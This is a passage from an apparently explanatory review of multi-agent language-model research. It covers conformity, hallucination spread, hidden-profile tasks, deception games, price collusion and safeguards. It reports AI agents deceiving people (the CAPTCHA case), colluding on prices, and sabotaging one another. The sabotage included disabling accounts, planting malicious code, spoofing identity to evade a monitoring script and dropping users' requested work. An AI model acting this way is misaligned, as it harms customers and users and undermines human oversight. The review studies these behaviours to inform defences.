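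The agents held their positions more firmly as the rounds went on, and more groups reached a consensus. On the maths problems, with all four models, groups with a wrong majority switched to the correct answer more often than groups with a correct majority switched to a wrong one. On the political statements, group opinion drifted to the right with three of the four models. The researchers suggest that discussion can amplify leanings that agents inherit from the underlying model.

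El and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts an agent's next position from its own leaning and its neighbours' positions. By their figures, a friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11–17% more influence than a friendly neighbour with the wrong one. On maths problems, agents even moved slightly towards the answers of neighbours whom the prompt called unfriendly. Correct neighbours probably had more influence because sound arguments are easier to find for a right answer, but the equation can't test this because it leaves out the content of the messages. Agents also looked at the problem again in every round, so if the equation underestimates their own ability to solve it, it will overestimate the influence of correct neighbours.

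In the small model, discussion affects only what agents say. In El and colleagues' study, it probably also changed what they thought, because agents can persuade each other with reasons. But the study recorded only one opinion per agent in each round, with no separate private judgement, so we can't tell from the data whether an agent that switched sides was convinced or conforming. The same uncertainty applies to the political drift. It looks like the effect of a shared bias, but it could have arisen without the agents misjudging each other.

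Chance also strongly affected the outcomes. The researchers ran each group four times with the same agents, question and links, and the runs often ended differently. The equation still predicted each agent's next position fairly well, including in groups of 64 that mixed two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In those groups, it scored about 80% on an accuracy measure that gives extra weight to the rare cases where an agent changed position.

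### Whose mistakes count in a network

So far every agent has had equal influence on the group, but influence can depend on who hears whom. Suppose ten agents all have λ = 0.75, and one of them persistently misreads the agents it hears by an amount *e*. If everyone hears everyone, or if the agents form a ring in which each hears two neighbours, the group's mean position eventually moves by 0.3*e*. In a star, the central agent hears the other nine, and they hear only the central agent. A misreading by the central agent then moves the mean by 1.33*e*, while one by an outer agent moves it by only 0.19*e*.

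If all ten agents share the misreading, however, the group moves by 3*e* in all of these networks. The formula λ*b*/(1 − λ) applies regardless of who listens to whom, as long as every agent puts the same total weight on others. Changing the links therefore doesn't reduce the effect of a shared mistake, though it can contain a mistake made by one agent.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested how network structure affects errors about the world. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. Six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, and each read its neighbours' previous answers before writing its own. The paper's amplification factor is the share of false claims in the last round divided by the share in the first. Its reproduction number estimates how many further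 false claims each false claim leads to.

When nobody interfered, only 1.8% of claims were false, and the amplification factor was 0.94, meaning that discussion slightly reduced the errors. Jamshidi also attacked the groups, for example by having one compromised agent make false claims in the first round or making the system's fact-checker accept false claims. He compared three networks under attack: a ring, a network that linked every agent to every other, and a "scale-free" network, in which a few hubs have most of the links.

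| Network under attack | Accuracy | False claims | Amplification factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 84.2% | 9.1% | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Fully connected | 80.8% | 12.6% | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Scale-free | 79.5% | 13.9% | 1.45 | 1.21 |

False claims spread least in the ring and most through the hubs of the scale-free network, as one would expect if well-connected agents pass on whatever they hear. With six agents, though, a scale-free network can hardly be more than one or two agents with extra links. In the ring, the reproduction number was below 1, which should mean that false claims die out, but their share grew by 18%. New false claims in later rounds could explain the growth.

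Oddly, two compromised agents making matching false claims also did less damage than one, with an amplification factor of 1.12 compared with 1.28. The abstract gives a factor of 1.34 for how much undefended groups amplify hallucinations, which is close to the average of the three attacked networks in the table. Readers could easily mistake this for the normal behaviour of such groups, but errors shrank in the runs without an attack. The experiment did not measure what agents believed about each other.

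### The facts that nobody asks for

Studies in which agents hold different pieces of information are more relevant to errors about others. Psychologists study such groups with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everybody knows point to the wrong choice and the facts only one member knows point to the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

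In one of them, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire has blocked the truck. The first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. The prompt doesn't mention that the agents have different information.

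Across 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best groups, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. On three of these tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

To find out where the groups failed, Li, Naito and Shirado changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. In one condition, every agent had to disclose everything it knew in its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round. In the third, for two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted.

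| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Full disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Summaries | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |

The agents could evidently use the facts once someone had stated them, but they failed to share or ask for them. Li, Naito and Shirado blame a failure to reason about what others might know but have not said. An agent that assumes its colleagues know what it knows has no reason to ask or tell them anything.

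That false assumption explains only part of the failure. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups answered correctly about 23% of the time in ordinary discussion. This rose to 37% when the agents were told that they had different information, and to 47% when they were told to share everything, compared with 73% for single agents given all the facts. Even without the mistaken belief, the agents often did not act on what they knew about each other, as in EnactToM.

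The hidden-profile results don't clearly show that a shared misreading does more damage with every round, as it does in the small model. Accuracy on the three tasks rose from 11% after five rounds of discussion to 23% after fifteen, then fell to 13% after twenty, and the fall is not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures. Larger groups seemed to benefit less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of six gained more than groups of five, and the researchers had only five tasks for each size above four.

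### Trusting a lone voice

More recent models can do much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Each model played 400 times. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other Claude models chose it 17–36% of the time, although single agents with all the facts chose it close to 100% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, so the facts that everyone shared were misleading the weaker groups.

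In a hidden profile, agents do better when they believe one colleague against the rest. Anthropic contrasts this with an experiment in which an agent relied on four scouts for information, one of which sometimes lied. In that experiment, the agent did better when it distrusted a source that contradicted the others. Anthropic therefore argues that making a model generally more sceptical or more trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other.

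Suppose three agents are 80% sure that option A is better, and a fourth reports a fact that, if true, would prove that B is better. An honest agent makes such a report only if it is true, while a liar makes it either way. If 5% of agents are liars, the report is true with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%, and the others should switch to B. If half are liars, the probability is 33% and they should stay with A. They should switch only if fewer than a quarter of agents are liars. The right response to the same report therefore depends on what the agents know about the speaker, and a fixed level of trust would lead to the wrong choice in one of these two groups.

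The argument for the trade-off is about adjusting a given model, and Anthropic's results don't show that better models must face it. Mythos 5 did best at pooling information, and its decisions also stayed about 85% accurate as the scout lied more, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Mythos 5 may have been better at judging which reports to believe.

### Copies of one model

The results of the small model depend on whether agents make the same mistakes about each other. Agents built on one base model are likely to, because they learned from the same text and have the same internal parameters. If a polite remark misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others. They differ only in their instructions, what they have seen and the randomness in their output.

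Self-projection works best between copies, so each agent's errors may be smaller in a group of copies, even though the group shares more of them. Suppose 100 agents on different models make independent errors of 0.3. Averaging their estimates typically reduces the error to 0.03. If 100 copies make errors of only 0.15, but with a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the error only to about 0.13, which is little better than one copy alone. The group of copies is then off by more than four times as much as the mixed group, even though each copy's own error is half as large.

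These correlations are invented, and there is little evidence about real ones. Anthropic observes that its agents often act alike. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another trial, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of project, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. These are anecdotes with no comparison group of people or mixed models, and they describe what agents do, not what they believe about each other. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

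Research on opinions has produced similar results. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues in which agents converged towards biases inherent in their model. But a group's bias can differ from that of its members. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. After many such pairings, whole groups could settle on a word that individual agents were unlikely to choose alone, so testing one copy of a model would not have revealed the group's eventual choice.

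Using several models may help limit the spread of errors, but when Jamshidi attacked groups that mixed three models, they still amplified false claims. He had no single-model groups for comparison, so the mixture may have limited the damage. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, so they could share some errors.

Researchers could measure the correlation directly by showing many agents the same discussion and asking each one what the speakers privately think. They could then compare how often two agents make the same mistake when they run on the same model and when they run on different models. None of the studies above did this, so it is not known whether ρ for real agents is closer to 0.1 or 0.8.

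## Deception, exploitation and collusion among agents that predict each other

Groups can fail because their members misread each other, but accurate models of others can do harm too. An agent that knows what another will believe can mislead it. Sellers that know how their rivals will react can keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### A bluff and its discount

An agent deceives another when it chooses a message because it expects the message to produce a false belief. A true statement can therefore be deceptive if the sender chose it to mislead, while an honest mistake is not deception. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, cites studies suggesting that people's ability to deceive depends on foreseeing and influencing what someone else will think. Street also mentions that GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites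 use to keep out automated programs.

Suppose that Ruth must sell her piano. Karl values it at £100 and will make a single offer of either £40 or £80. Half of the sellers in Ruth's position have another buyer who would pay £70, and they always say so. If Ruth has no other buyer, she will accept either offer, but she can first claim to have one. If she then accepts £40, Karl will know that she lied, and she would pay £10 to avoid that embarrassment.

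| Other buyer? | Ruth claims to have one? | Karl offers | Ruth gets | Karl gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | £40 | £40 | £60 |
| No | Yes | £80 | £80 | £20 |
| No | Yes | £40 | £30 | £60 |
| Yes | Yes | £80 | £80 | £20 |
| Yes | Yes | £40 | £70 | £0 |

A bluff gains Ruth £40 if Karl believes it and loses her £10 if he doesn't, so it is worth trying only if she thinks he is more than 20% likely to believe it. To judge that chance, she needs a second-order belief about how often Karl thinks sellers lie.

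Karl can model Ruth's incentives in turn. If he thinks a share *q* of sellers who have no other buyer will bluff, a claim to have one is true with probability 1/(1 + *q*). Offering £80 gives him £20 for certain. Offering £40 gives him £60 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true, or 60*q*/(1 + *q*) on average. He should offer £80 only if *q* is below one half. If he expects one in five of these sellers to bluff, he should be 83% sure the claim is true and offer £80. If he expects four in five to bluff, he should be only 56% sure and offer £40.

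Too much doubt also costs money. Suppose one in five of these sellers bluff but Karl assumes they all do. He offers £40 after every claim and gets £10 on average, half what he would get by paying £80. If Ruth is honest, she sells to the other buyer for £70, so she and Karl together lose £30. If Karl will offer £40 whatever she says, she also has no reason to tell him about the other buyer.

The loss remains even when both models are accurate. Suppose that Ruth bluffs half the time when she has no other buyer, and Karl pays £80 after one claim in five. Each strategy is then a best response to the other, and on average Ruth gets £56 and Karl gets £30. If Ruth could not lie, and Karl knew it, they would average £60 and £40. A promise not to lie would not achieve this, because once Karl trusted her, Ruth could gain £40 by breaking it.

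### Winning without deceiving

Getting the desired outcome doesn't prove that an agent deceived anyone, since the other agent might have acted the same way anyway. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore measures changes in what listeners believe. Its benchmark, AmongUs-X, uses the game Among Us, in which one or two hidden impostors try to kill the other players, the crew. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or by voting out every impostor. Language models play all five to seven characters. Before and after each discussion, every agent estimates the probability that each of the other players is an impostor.

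An impostor's deceptive efficacy is how much the crew's average suspicion of it falls from before the discussion to after it. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error in the crew's estimates. Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models. The table shows six of the models in games where one model played every role.

| Model | Games impostors won | Detection | Deceptive efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
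| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% | 0.857 | −0.112 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.8% | 0.854 | −0.167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | 0.836 | −0.156 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 0.824 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 0.777 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 0.761 | −0.023 |

Deceptive efficacy was negative for all 21 models, so on average impostors left discussions under more suspicion than before. They still won some games, mostly by killing efficiently and surviving. When different models played each other, impostors' ratings based on wins correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy and at 0.47 with a measure of survival. Crew ratings correlated at 0.81 with detection. Nguyen cites a similar result from Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in which an AI system consistently beat people at the board game Diplomacy despite difficulty with deception and persuasion.

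Mirakhor's conclusion that impostors won without ever successfully deceiving anyone is too strong. For the DeepSeek model, the average change in suspicion was close to zero and individual changes typically differed from it by 0.15, so suspicion must have fallen in many discussions. The score also compares beliefs before and after a discussion in which everyone speaks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a lie. If the crew's evidence would have raised suspicion of an impostor from 50% to 90%, but a lie means it rises only to 60%, the lie worked, yet the score is −0.1 because suspicion still increased.

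The simulator also affected the results. It gave impostors a choice of prepared lies, checked players' claims about where they had been, and told listeners when it detected a lie. A filter also rejected statements in which impostors gave themselves away. With the filter, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would deceive a listener without such aids.

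Mirakhor also describes detection as solved, but the average score in games with two impostors among six players was 0.749. An agent that gave every player the same 37% chance of being an impostor, roughly the true proportion, would have scored slightly higher, at about 0.77.

### Credulous players and one aggressor

An agent can also exploit others by predicting that they won't defend themselves. In Diplomacy, seven players representing European powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring so that each year a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. All seven can therefore score well by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to invade.

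The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games lasting ten years. GPT-4 did best when every player used the same model. They then replaced one or two players with exploiters, which began by playing exactly like the GPT-4 agents. After three years, or once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, the exploiters switched to a program trained to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy. Near the end, or once an exploiter had captured more than ten centres, they disarmed and collected points.

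A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The language-model agents kept disarming even when their neighbours were openly aggressive, and kept attributing peaceful motives to them. Mukobi and colleagues call the agents "extremely dovish and credulous". The evidence is thin, with five games for each ordinary condition and one for each set of exploiters, and the models are three years old. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* cites a 2025 study by Fontana and colleagues that also found earlier language models more forgiving and slower to retaliate than people.

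The exploiters in Mukobi and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment needed no theory of mind, because they followed a timetable that the researchers had written. The researchers had first tried prompting language models to exploit the other agents, but that worked much less well. Nguyen uses the result to warn that agents with an advanced theory of mind might exploit each other, but it is better evidence of the harm done when victims model an aggressor badly.

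Mukobi and colleagues also proved that early disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players, if the other players are ready to seize the territory of anyone who attacks and have enough time left to do it. Each player then keeps the peace because it predicts how the others would react.

### High prices without an agreement

The same kind of prediction can keep prices high. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them £10, to a total of 100 customers a week. Customers will pay up to £20 and go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices match. At £20, each shop earns £500 a week. If one cuts its price to £19, it earns £900 that week. If the other responds by selling at cost from then on, neither earns anything afterwards.

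A shop that expects this response can earn £900 now by cutting its price, or £500 a week by holding it for as long as the market lasts. If each week the market has a probability δ of continuing to the next, holding the price earns £500/(1 − δ) on average, which is more than £900 when δ is above 44%. With eight shops, each earns only £125 a week at the high price, so δ must be above 86%. Economists call this tacit collusion. Sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Customers can end up paying twice the shops' cost even when the shops' models of each other are perfectly accurate.

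High prices alone don't show that sellers are predicting each other's behaviour. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how much profit each price brings over time. The programs learned from their own payoffs alone to charge high prices. When one cut its price, the other punished it and both then returned to the high price, which is the usual sign of tacit collusion. Something similar may happen in real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon Marketplace.

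An even simpler program can produce high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran markets in which the cheaper of two sellers takes every customer. Most standard learning programs ended near the competitive price. The main exception was UCB, which picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit and learns only from its own results. Two copies of UCB stayed near the highest allowed price, at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is that maximum.

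Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model sellers quickly reached high prices without instructions to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes to a prompt's wording could substantially alter those prices. They also examined situations that did not arise in normal play, and concluded that the agents' concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. This is some evidence that the agents predict each other, because worrying about a price war involves forecasting how rivals will react. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) likewise interprets their question as a test of whether the agents expect rewards and punishments.

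What pricing agents see may also affect whether they keep prices high. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw the full record of prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round kept prices high when they played each other. Other agents saw summaries of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose how likely they were to charge each price. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices.

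Bichler and colleagues could explain the second group's behaviour with a simple search rule that doesn't involve predicting the rival. Under this rule, an agent keeps most of its previous plan, gives more weight to prices that recently made a profit, and occasionally tries slightly higher ones. The first group is harder to interpret. The researchers say these agents may pass up a profitable price cut because they expect it to lower the rival's future prices, but a habit of matching the rival's last price could produce the same record. The best evidence of prediction comes from games against fixed programs that undercut whatever the agent charges. The agents quickly learned to set a high price, which raised the program's price too, although they might also have discovered this by trial and error.

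Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as sellers with the same wholesale costs. When the agents could exchange private messages, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The collusion was explicit rather than tacit, and the message clearly refers to how the sellers would react to each other.

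When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but doesn't report how high the prices were. Sellers in a competitive market also tend to charge the same price, so matching prices alone don't show collusion. The agents may also have made similar choices because they ran on similar models. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

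Researchers could distinguish prediction from habit by truthfully telling a seller that its rivals can't change their prices again. A seller that holds its price only because it expects retaliation should then undercut them, while one that copies the last price should not.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested agents whose goals conflicted. It gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

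Agents running on every model tested quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent, programming in Rust, planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. This depended on correctly predicting how the script would respond. The agents could predict each other well enough to do damage, but they were wrong about why the others were in their way.

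In some runs the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out, or never settled. But in some runs with the stronger models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others before making peace.

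Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider other agents' goals. The experiment doesn't test this, since newer models differ in many other ways, including how readily they defer to people. Telling some agents the others' instructions at the start would show how much of the sabotage came from misreading each other's motives.

### Whether better models of others make agents safer

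Street argues that theory of mind could help language models handle conflicts between different users' values and give them an advantage over competitors. Some evidence supports the hope that it will be beneficial. In Mirakhor's games, larger models were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving the crew. The aggressor in Welfare Diplomacy succeeded because its victims misjudged it. Modelling the other agents also reduced GPT-4o's privacy violations in SOTOPIA-TOM. In the piano example, when a seller makes a claim, Karl earns twice as much if he knows that only one seller in five bluffs as he does if he trusts nobody. Honest sellers also do better.

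This evidence doesn't show that detection will keep ahead of deception, because the simulator helped both sides in Mirakhor's games and no experiment here gave a strong deceiver and a strong detector the same task without such help. Greater ability doesn't guarantee concern for others, either. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* reports that more capable models were not always better at choosing the actions that maximised total welfare. In situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, models cooperated 44% of the time, within the 40–60% range found in studies of people.

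Trust between agents can also harm outsiders. The mutual understanding that helps programmers stop fighting would also let sellers stop competing, at their customers' expense. Customers who rely on their own shopping agents may be at a further disadvantage. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers separately learned complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases, without any agreement between them. Shopping agents that modelled the sellers' incentives might resist this.

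Even a peaceful compromise may not serve the users who instructed the agents. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. One Rust agent proposed an objective test it expected to win, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to "be seen as metric shopping". The other two accepted defeat and gave up the work their users had requested.

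## Safeguards for group decisions

### Recording judgements before discussion

The simplest safeguard is to have each agent write down its answer and its reasons before it sees anyone else's. This targets conformity and cascades, because an agent can't copy an answer it hasn't seen. A vote on these first answers uses every agent's evidence, whereas a cascade would lose most of it.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses such records for the whole discussion. Members answer a question anonymously and in writing. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually with the reasons, and the members answer again. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the median or a vote as the group's decision. Members can still learn from each other, but they don't know who holds which view. In a 1999 review of experiments with people, Gene Rowe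 and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied with them in two.

The evidence for language-model agents is indirect. Agents in PHANTOM-BENCH were more accurate before they read their colleagues' vague comments than afterwards, which is a reason to keep their first answers. But discussion helped the groups that El and colleagues tested on maths problems, so the PHANTOM-BENCH result isn't a reason to skip it. In the refuge task, where each of four agents held one of the decisive facts, all four first votes would probably have been wrong. A Delphi summary would help such a group only if it included the facts as well as the votes.

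The details of the decision procedure may matter too. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian research body Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents can conform even in a vote if they see how the others voted. They also expect early speakers to have too much influence and extra rounds of discussion to weaken good proposals through repeated compromise. They suggest varying each of these features in tests, but report no measurements of their own.

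### Choosing the answer that is more popular than forecast

Group members who answer privately can still make the same mistake. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. The minority who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find such a minority. Each member gives an answer and forecasts how the others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then picks the answer that is more common than the members forecast.

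Suppose 65% of a group vote "yes", but members predicted, on average, that 75% would. "No" then has 35% of the vote instead of the predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no" even though most members voted "yes".

To see why this can work, suppose the members know that 65% of them would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. They don't know which is the case, so they forecast a yes share between 65% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 65% vote yes, so the correct answer, no, gets a larger share than forecast. If it is the capital, 90% vote yes, and the correct answer again gets a larger share than forecast.

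Asking members how confident they are can't replace the forecasts. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which two thirds of an ideally rational group say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first and yes to the second, so votes and confidence alone aren't enough to tell the questions apart. But the forecasts average 81% yes on the first question and 42% on the second, and the rule gets both right.

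The proof that the rule picks the best answer requires a large group whose members know roughly how popular each answer would be in each case, treat their own answer as one piece of evidence about which case they are in, and report honestly. It also requires the true answer to be more common when it is true than when it is false. Even then, the best answer given what the members know may be wrong if their evidence is misleading.

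Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions put to people, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information. The rule helped with art prices because people rightly assume that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared assumption once for every voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional recognised that it was expensive 30% of the time, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

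A member can manipulate the result by submitting a falsely low forecast for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding members for accurate forecasts to discourage this.

The closest test with language models is less favourable. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved that in their setting the right answer's average lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule, but a larger average lead needn't mean more right answers. Their main setting assumes that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, which excludes questions like the one about Philadelphia, though they say their results extend beyond this case. They also calculated the forecasts from how often the models' answers coincide instead of asking the models for them, so they did not test the rule in its original form.

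Agents that predict others by self-projection would make the rule useless. If every member in the example expected everyone else to agree with them, 65% would forecast that everyone votes yes and 35% that no one does. The average forecast would be 65%, the same as the actual share, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular. Anyone who uses the rule with copies of one model should therefore first check that the copies' forecasts contain more information than their own answers.

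### Recording why a belief changed

A group of agents may begin with independent judgements and later lose track of why it abandoned them. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that agents record each belief (a stored claim that guides later actions), its strength, the evidence for it and the reliability of the source.

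In this design, a language model reads an incoming message and proposes a change to the record. A program then checks where the evidence came from and decides whether to accept the change, reduce it, hold it for verification or reject it. If five messages repeat one report, the program traces them to that report and counts them as a single source. Tracing sources this way is meant to counter both cascades and groups of accounts that pretend to agree independently.

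The most that one message can change the strength of a belief is

η × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)

where *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim, *r* measures pressure such as urgency or appeals to authority, and η sets the scale. Take η = 1 and *u* = 0.2. A well-supported message with *Q* = 0.9 and no pressure can move the belief by up to 0.72. A pushy message with *Q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5 can move it by only 0.12. But five pushy messages could still move it by 0.6 in total, so the program also checks whether the accumulated change exceeds what all the evidence supports.

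Li and colleagues tested a prototype with GPT-4o-mini over four rounds of messages. The attacks included repeated persuasion by one source and gradual shifts in meaning by a trusted source. They measured how many harmful changes entered the agent's record and how many legitimate changes each defence blocked.

| Defence | Harmful changes accepted, of 240 | Legitimate changes blocked, of 219 |
|---|---|---|
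| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of trusted sources | 24 | 0 |
| Trained classifier | 20 | 10 |
| Full system without checks for shared sources and accumulated change | 74 | 0 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |

Without the two checks, the system did no better than having no defence, so all of the benefit came from them. The attacks were of the kinds these checks are meant to catch, so the result is evidence that the checks work as designed, but little evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who knows how to avoid them. On a simpler test of 400 attacks, the full system and a plain list of trusted tools both stopped every attack.

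Li and colleagues give a formula that would reduce the effect of other agents' agreement when their evidence is weak or their sources are not independent. Its use in groups remains a proposal, because they tested their prototypes only for protecting a single agent, and their group simulations assume how beliefs change. They have not yet tested forged sources. A language model's record of why a belief changed may also cite evidence that was not the real reason, but an auditor can still use the record to check whether that evidence justifies the new belief.

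### Treating a message as evidence about its sender

A message can come from a genuine, reliable source and still contain a bad inference. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could shut down part of a mobile phone network. After an outage, thousands of devices try to reconnect at once, and their requests clog the control channels, so hardly any user data gets through. An agent trained on ordinary traffic correctly detects that data use has fallen below 2% but wrongly reports that the cell is idle. An energy-saving agent accepts the report and switches off capacity, which turns the congestion into an outage.

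Language-model agents may be prone to accepting such conclusions. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports a simulation in which agents talked in pairs, each with priorities hidden from the other. When asked what its partner believed about it, an agent matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper attributes this to agents tracking what the conversation contains without forming a separate model of the private facts behind it.

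Chergui and colleagues propose that an agent receiving a report should work out what data the sender could see and what a neutral observer would conclude from the same data. The receiver then divides the sender's stated confidence by how far the report departs from that conclusion, and gives the report more weight when the result is higher. A surprising report can still count for a lot if the sender has data that support it, so this method differs from ignoring agents that disagree.

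A simulation tested the method in a single cell with five agents, each running on a small language model. Only the Mobility Manager had learned to recognise this kind of congestion. The other four, including the agent receiving the reports, judged the cell to be idle.

| Sender | Conclusion | Stated confidence | Departure from expectation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Manager | Right | 40.0 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
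| Energy Saver | Wrong | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| Slice Guardian | Wrong | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Anomaly Detector | Wrong | 2.9 | 12.0 | 0.04 |

The receiver gave the most weight to the Mobility Manager, the one agent that was right, and chose the correct action in every trial. But the Mobility Manager's report departed further from expectation than two of the wrong ones did, and it received the most weight because its stated confidence was about twelve times as high. If the Energy Saver had been wrong with a confidence of 40, it would have received more weight than the Mobility Manager unless its departure from expectation had also risen above 6.7. The simulation did not include a confidently wrong sender, though language models are notorious for confident errors. Chergui and colleagues suggest grading agents over time on whether their confidence proves justified, but they don't report a test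 of this and have not tried the system on real network equipment.

The method worked with two levels of modelling but almost never with one or three. This result comes from one scenario, and the agents in it always used a fixed depth, unlike those that adapt their reasoning depth to a partner.

An agent can't recover information that the sender has no reason to reveal, however it reads the messages. Chergui and colleagues apply a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a sender who wants a different outcome from the receiver can credibly report only broad bands, such as "high" and "low", rather than exact values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a sender whose preferred outcome differs from the receiver's by 0.05 can credibly distinguish at most three bands. At a difference of 0.25, there is only one band, so the message conveys nothing.

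### Learning whom to trust

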